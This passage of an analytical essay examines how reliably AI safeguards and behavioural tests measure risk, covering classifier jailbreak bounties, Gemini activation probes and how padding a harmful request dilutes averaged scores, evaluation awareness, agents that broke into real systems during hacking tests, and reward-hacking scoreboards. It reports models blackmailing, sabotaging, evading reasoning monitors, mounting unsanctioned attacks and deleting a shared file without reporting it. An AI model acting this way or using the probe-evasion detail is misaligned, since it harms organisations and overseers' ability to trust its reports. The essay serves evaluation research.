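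The 0.05% flag rate includes correct flags as well as false alarms, so the false positive rate can hardly be higher. That is about a hundred times lower than the 5% false positive rate used to compare text detectors in the RAID contest. Even so, most flags may be false. If one exchange in 100,000 were a real attempt to get help with a weapon, the system would flag 50 exchanges for each such attempt, and at most one of those flags would be correct.

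Recall can't be measured on real traffic because nobody knows how many attacks got through. Anthropic therefore paid people to look for a single method that would get past the classifiers and make the model answer eight forbidden questions. Cunningham and colleagues count a method as a serious weakness if it got answers to more than five of the eight questions, each at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's by their grading.

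| System | Attack queries | Serious weaknesses | Per million queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| First generation | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 |
| Single classifier that reads question and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 |
| Two-stage version of the same idea | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 |

The newer designs appear to halve the rate, but the counts are small. If the first two systems were equally weak, a result this favourable to the second would occur by chance about a quarter of the time. Pooling the two newer systems lowers that chance to about 8%, so the improvement is probably real, though its size is uncertain. Anthropic also changed the bounty terms and the questions for the last system.

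No paid tester found a method that got the two-stage system to give all eight answers in nearly as much detail as an unguarded model would. Experts outside the bounty programme did find such methods, using automated tools and substantial effort. The final production system also withstood more than 1,700 hours of testing, but the earlier result is a reason to think this shows only what those testers could do with that budget.

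A classifier can also fail in ways that no test of it would reveal. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a blogger's reading of the company's own assessment, Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers. If the gap left some traffic unscreened, the classifiers' scores were irrelevant to that traffic.

### Google's probes and the problem of length

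Google DeepMind uses *activation probes* to screen prompts to its Gemini models for cyberattacks. These are small classifiers that read the numbers the model computes internally as it processes a prompt. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports that a good probe costs over 10,000 times less to run than a language model doing the same job, but that probes trained on short prompts failed on long ones.

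Long prompts are harder to classify, as a made-up example shows. Suppose a probe scores each token (a word or part of one) and averages the scores. A harmful request of 100 tokens that all score 1 has an average of 1. If someone pastes it into a harmless document of 9,900 tokens that all score 0, the average falls to 0.01. Using the highest score instead avoids this dilution but causes more false alarms on long prompts. If one harmless token in a million gets a stray high score, a prompt of 100 tokens has a 0.01% chance of causing a false alarm, and one of 100,000 tokens has a 9.5% chance. As a compromise, one of DeepMind's designs takes a weighted average over each run of ten neighbouring tokens and then uses the highest of these averages.

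The team's test was stricter than most contests. They set thresholds on one collection of prompts and tested on others that the probes had not trained on, including long documents, random long traffic, known jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards) and automated attacks. The new designs handled long inputs, but jailbreaks and multi-turn conversations remained partly unsolved, and the techniques did not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt.

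The best system combined a probe with a language model. The probe classified the clear cases and passed the uncertain 8% to the language model. This gave a lower error rate than either alone, although Kramár and colleagues warn that the error bars are wide. Google has since deployed probes based on this work.

### Training on the test

A test of a model's own behaviour acts as a detector, and the model is the item it examines. A developer who trains a model until it passes is therefore like a malware author who tries variants against an antivirus product until one gets through. Even if the developer means well, a pass is ambiguous, because training may have removed the fault or only the signs of it that this test detects.

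Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues ran this experiment at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026). They trained copies of Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, on different material and measured how often each copy misbehaved in fictional dilemmas. The model could pursue its goal in these dilemmas by blackmail, by sabotaging research or by framing someone for a crime.

| Extra training | Amount, in tokens | Misbehaviour on the test |
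|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Dilemmas like the test's, in which the AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with the AI also explaining its ethical reasons | 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | about 1% |
| Conversations in which a user faces a dilemma and the AI gives advice | 3 million | about 1% |

The last two rows have about the same score, but the model trained to give advice did best on a separate automated audit covering many other situations. Training on dilemmas like those in the test did not reduce misbehaviour on the audit. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model that Anthropic released, was trained on such dilemmas and almost never resorted to blackmail in the test. But in situations very different from that training, it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

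This effect is much larger than the point or so that contest entrants usually gain by tuning to a leaderboard. Most entrants only use scores to choose between versions of a detector, whereas Anthropic trained on tens of thousands of scenarios built to resemble the test. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much overall. A low rate on a behavioural test is therefore more informative when the developer discloses how closely the training material resembled the test.

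The audit is not conclusive, because it is also an automated test, and developers could eventually train on material that resembles it.

### When a model suspects a test

Unlike a faked video, a model may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. Researchers call this recognition *evaluation awareness*. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, an Anthropic model from November 2026. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

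How much this matters depends on how far suspicion changes behaviour. Let a be the share of test runs in which the model suspects a test, m₁ its rate of misbehaviour in those runs, and m₂ its rate in the others. Then

measured rate = a·m₁ + (1 − a)·m₂

If the model is suspicious in 96% of runs (a = 0.96) and never misbehaves in them, its misbehavior rate in the remaining runs (m₂) is 25 times the measured rate. A measured rate of 0.2% would then correspond to 5% among unsuspecting runs. A test with no failures would also be much weaker evidence of safety. Normally, no failures in 1,000 independent runs would put a 95% upper bound of 0.3% on the failure rate. If only the 40 unsuspecting runs were informative, the bound would be about 7%.

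That is the pessimistic case. The model may consider that it is being tested without believing it, and the thought may not change its behaviour. It may also suspect tests during real work, which would make test conditions closer to real use than the 96% suggests. Testers could measure how often it raises the possibility in real traffic. They could also compare test runs in which the model does and does not suspect a test, though the two groups probably differ in other ways, since the most artificial scenarios may also offer the strongest temptations.

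Testers usually learn that a model suspects a test from its written reasoning, which is an incomplete record. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing it was being evaluated, and in some tests was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026), OpenAI supplements set tests with monitoring during training and internal use, and with auditing agents that look for misbehaviour.

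### Tests that reached real systems

A model's belief that it is being tested can make its behaviour worse as well as better. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during hacking tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the open internet. Anthropic judged that the models had pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, but it found no attempt at concealment.

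In a hacking exercise, breaking in is the assigned task, so a model that believes it is in one has less reason to hold back. This is the opposite of what a simple rule such as "models behave better when they suspect a test" would predict. Commands that earn a good score against a practice target are a serious failure against a company's server, so testers couldn't label these transcripts correctly until they knew which systems the model had connected to.

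Finding the incidents was itself a detection problem. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet, and found three cases. That search missed a set of transcripts containing the fourth case, which the company found in August while assembling material for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million it flagged. This second search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

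Four in 481 million is about one in 120 million. The pool was deliberately wide, so the rate within hacking tests was much higher, but a random sample of a million transcripts from the whole pool would have had less than a 1% chance of including any of the four. If the second review had wrongly flagged one transcript in 10,000, people would have had about 920 false alarms to check.

AISI also had an incident, which it describes in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Its testers had given agents internet access to mirror the tools an attacker would have, and in a few runs the agents acted against real systems. AISI paused its highest-risk hacking tests, restricted internet access and added live monitoring. These precautions are sensible, but they may make the tests less realistic, and realism was the reason for allowing internet access.

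AISI avoided the danger in its test of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra by using language models to simulate the whole environment, including the supposed outside targets. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that the model carried out forbidden attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. Running the older models on the new test makes this comparison informative, just as entering an old winner in a new contest does. The absolute rates are harder to apply to deployed use, because AISI had switched off the classifiers meant to block such attacks in order to see what the model would attempt. The model may also have treated a simulation differently from the real internet.

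### What 25 scenarios can show

In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched a public scoreboard for AI models. One of its tests measures *reward hacking*, which is cheating to satisfy a task's scoring system or stated goal. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the example of an agent that was asked to free up space in a shared cache. The agent deleted a large file another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

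Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* scores each model by the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol scored 0.8% and 1.1%, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, xAI's Grok 4.7 scored 50.9%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 62.8%.

The gap between the first three models and the last two is far too large to be luck, but the order at the top is less certain. A model would score 0.8% if it cheated in a fifth of the runs of one scenario and never in the other 24, and the confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. Repeating a scenario improves the estimate for that scenario but doesn't add a new situation. Even if the 25 scenarios were a random sample of everything agents do, a model that never cheated in any of them could still be prone to cheating in up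 to 11% of situations. Gray Swan wrote the scenarios itself, so that bound doesn't strictly apply to ordinary work.

Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, relays the argument that small offences matter because they are a warning about settings with more at stake. Faisal offers some support, citing Anthropic's finding that models which learned to cheat in training went on to more serious misbehaviour. But nobody has established how much more dangerous a score of 4% is than a score of 1%.

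Gray Swan keeps its scenarios private, so developers can't train on the exact items. But the tracker publishes results for each environment, so they could still write thousands of similar tasks. The Claude Sonnet 4 experiments suggest that scores would then fall towards zero, and the scoreboard would no longer distinguish honest models from those that had learned to behave in tasks of this kind. There is no evidence that anyone has done this. Gray Swan also sells private evaluations to developers, and if these used the same scenarios, a developer could get feedback many times before each release. A second set of scenarios in unfamiliar environments would help reveal such tuning, if Gray Swan rarely reported the scores.

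A buyer also shouldn't treat the cheating score as a measure of safety in general. Google's newest models were among the strongest in the tracker's test of hidden instructions planted in the material an agent reads. The tracker's misuse scores give the chance that a single attack attempt succeeds, which was 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra on chemical weapons. If attempts were independent, a hundred of them would give a 76% chance of at least one success.

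### Severe failures and unknown labels

The video site in the test plan could collect hundreds of fakes and have reviewers confirm each one. AI developers may be unable to do either for the failures that worry them most. To show with 95% confidence that a model takes a catastrophic action no more than once in ten million tasks, testers would need about 30 million realistic runs without a failure. They instead build scenarios that make the failure more likely, and then have to infer from the model's behaviour in those scenarios how it will behave in use.

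Even a full transcript may not reveal the correct label. A model that behaves well because it has good aims can produce the same text as one that behaves well because it suspects a test. Simpler misbehaviour can also go undetected. NIST used a tool to search old test records for agents that had looked up solutions they weren't meant to see. People confirmed each case the tool detected, but NIST warns that it may have missed others. AISI also treats its counts of cheating as lower bounds.

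Developers therefore combine test results with other arguments. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) rates the risk from misaligned models as low. Part of its case is that the company's experience with earlier models makes severe hidden misalignment unlikely in the current ones. This inference assumes that the new models resemble the earlier ones, and a similar assumption often failed for detectors. The report also lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes.

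METR reviewed this part of the report in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version, so they checked the argument and did not test the models. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, but it made no redactions and the conclusions did not change. METR (2026) had also worked from an unredacted text for an earlier report, on Claude Opus 4.6.

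The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was low, but they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk, and they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that the public version leaves out made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. They agreed with the low rating mainly because the models' capabilities were still limited, and gave less weight to the safeguards and the alignment training. That reason would weaken as models became more capable, even if their scores on every behavioural test stayed the same.
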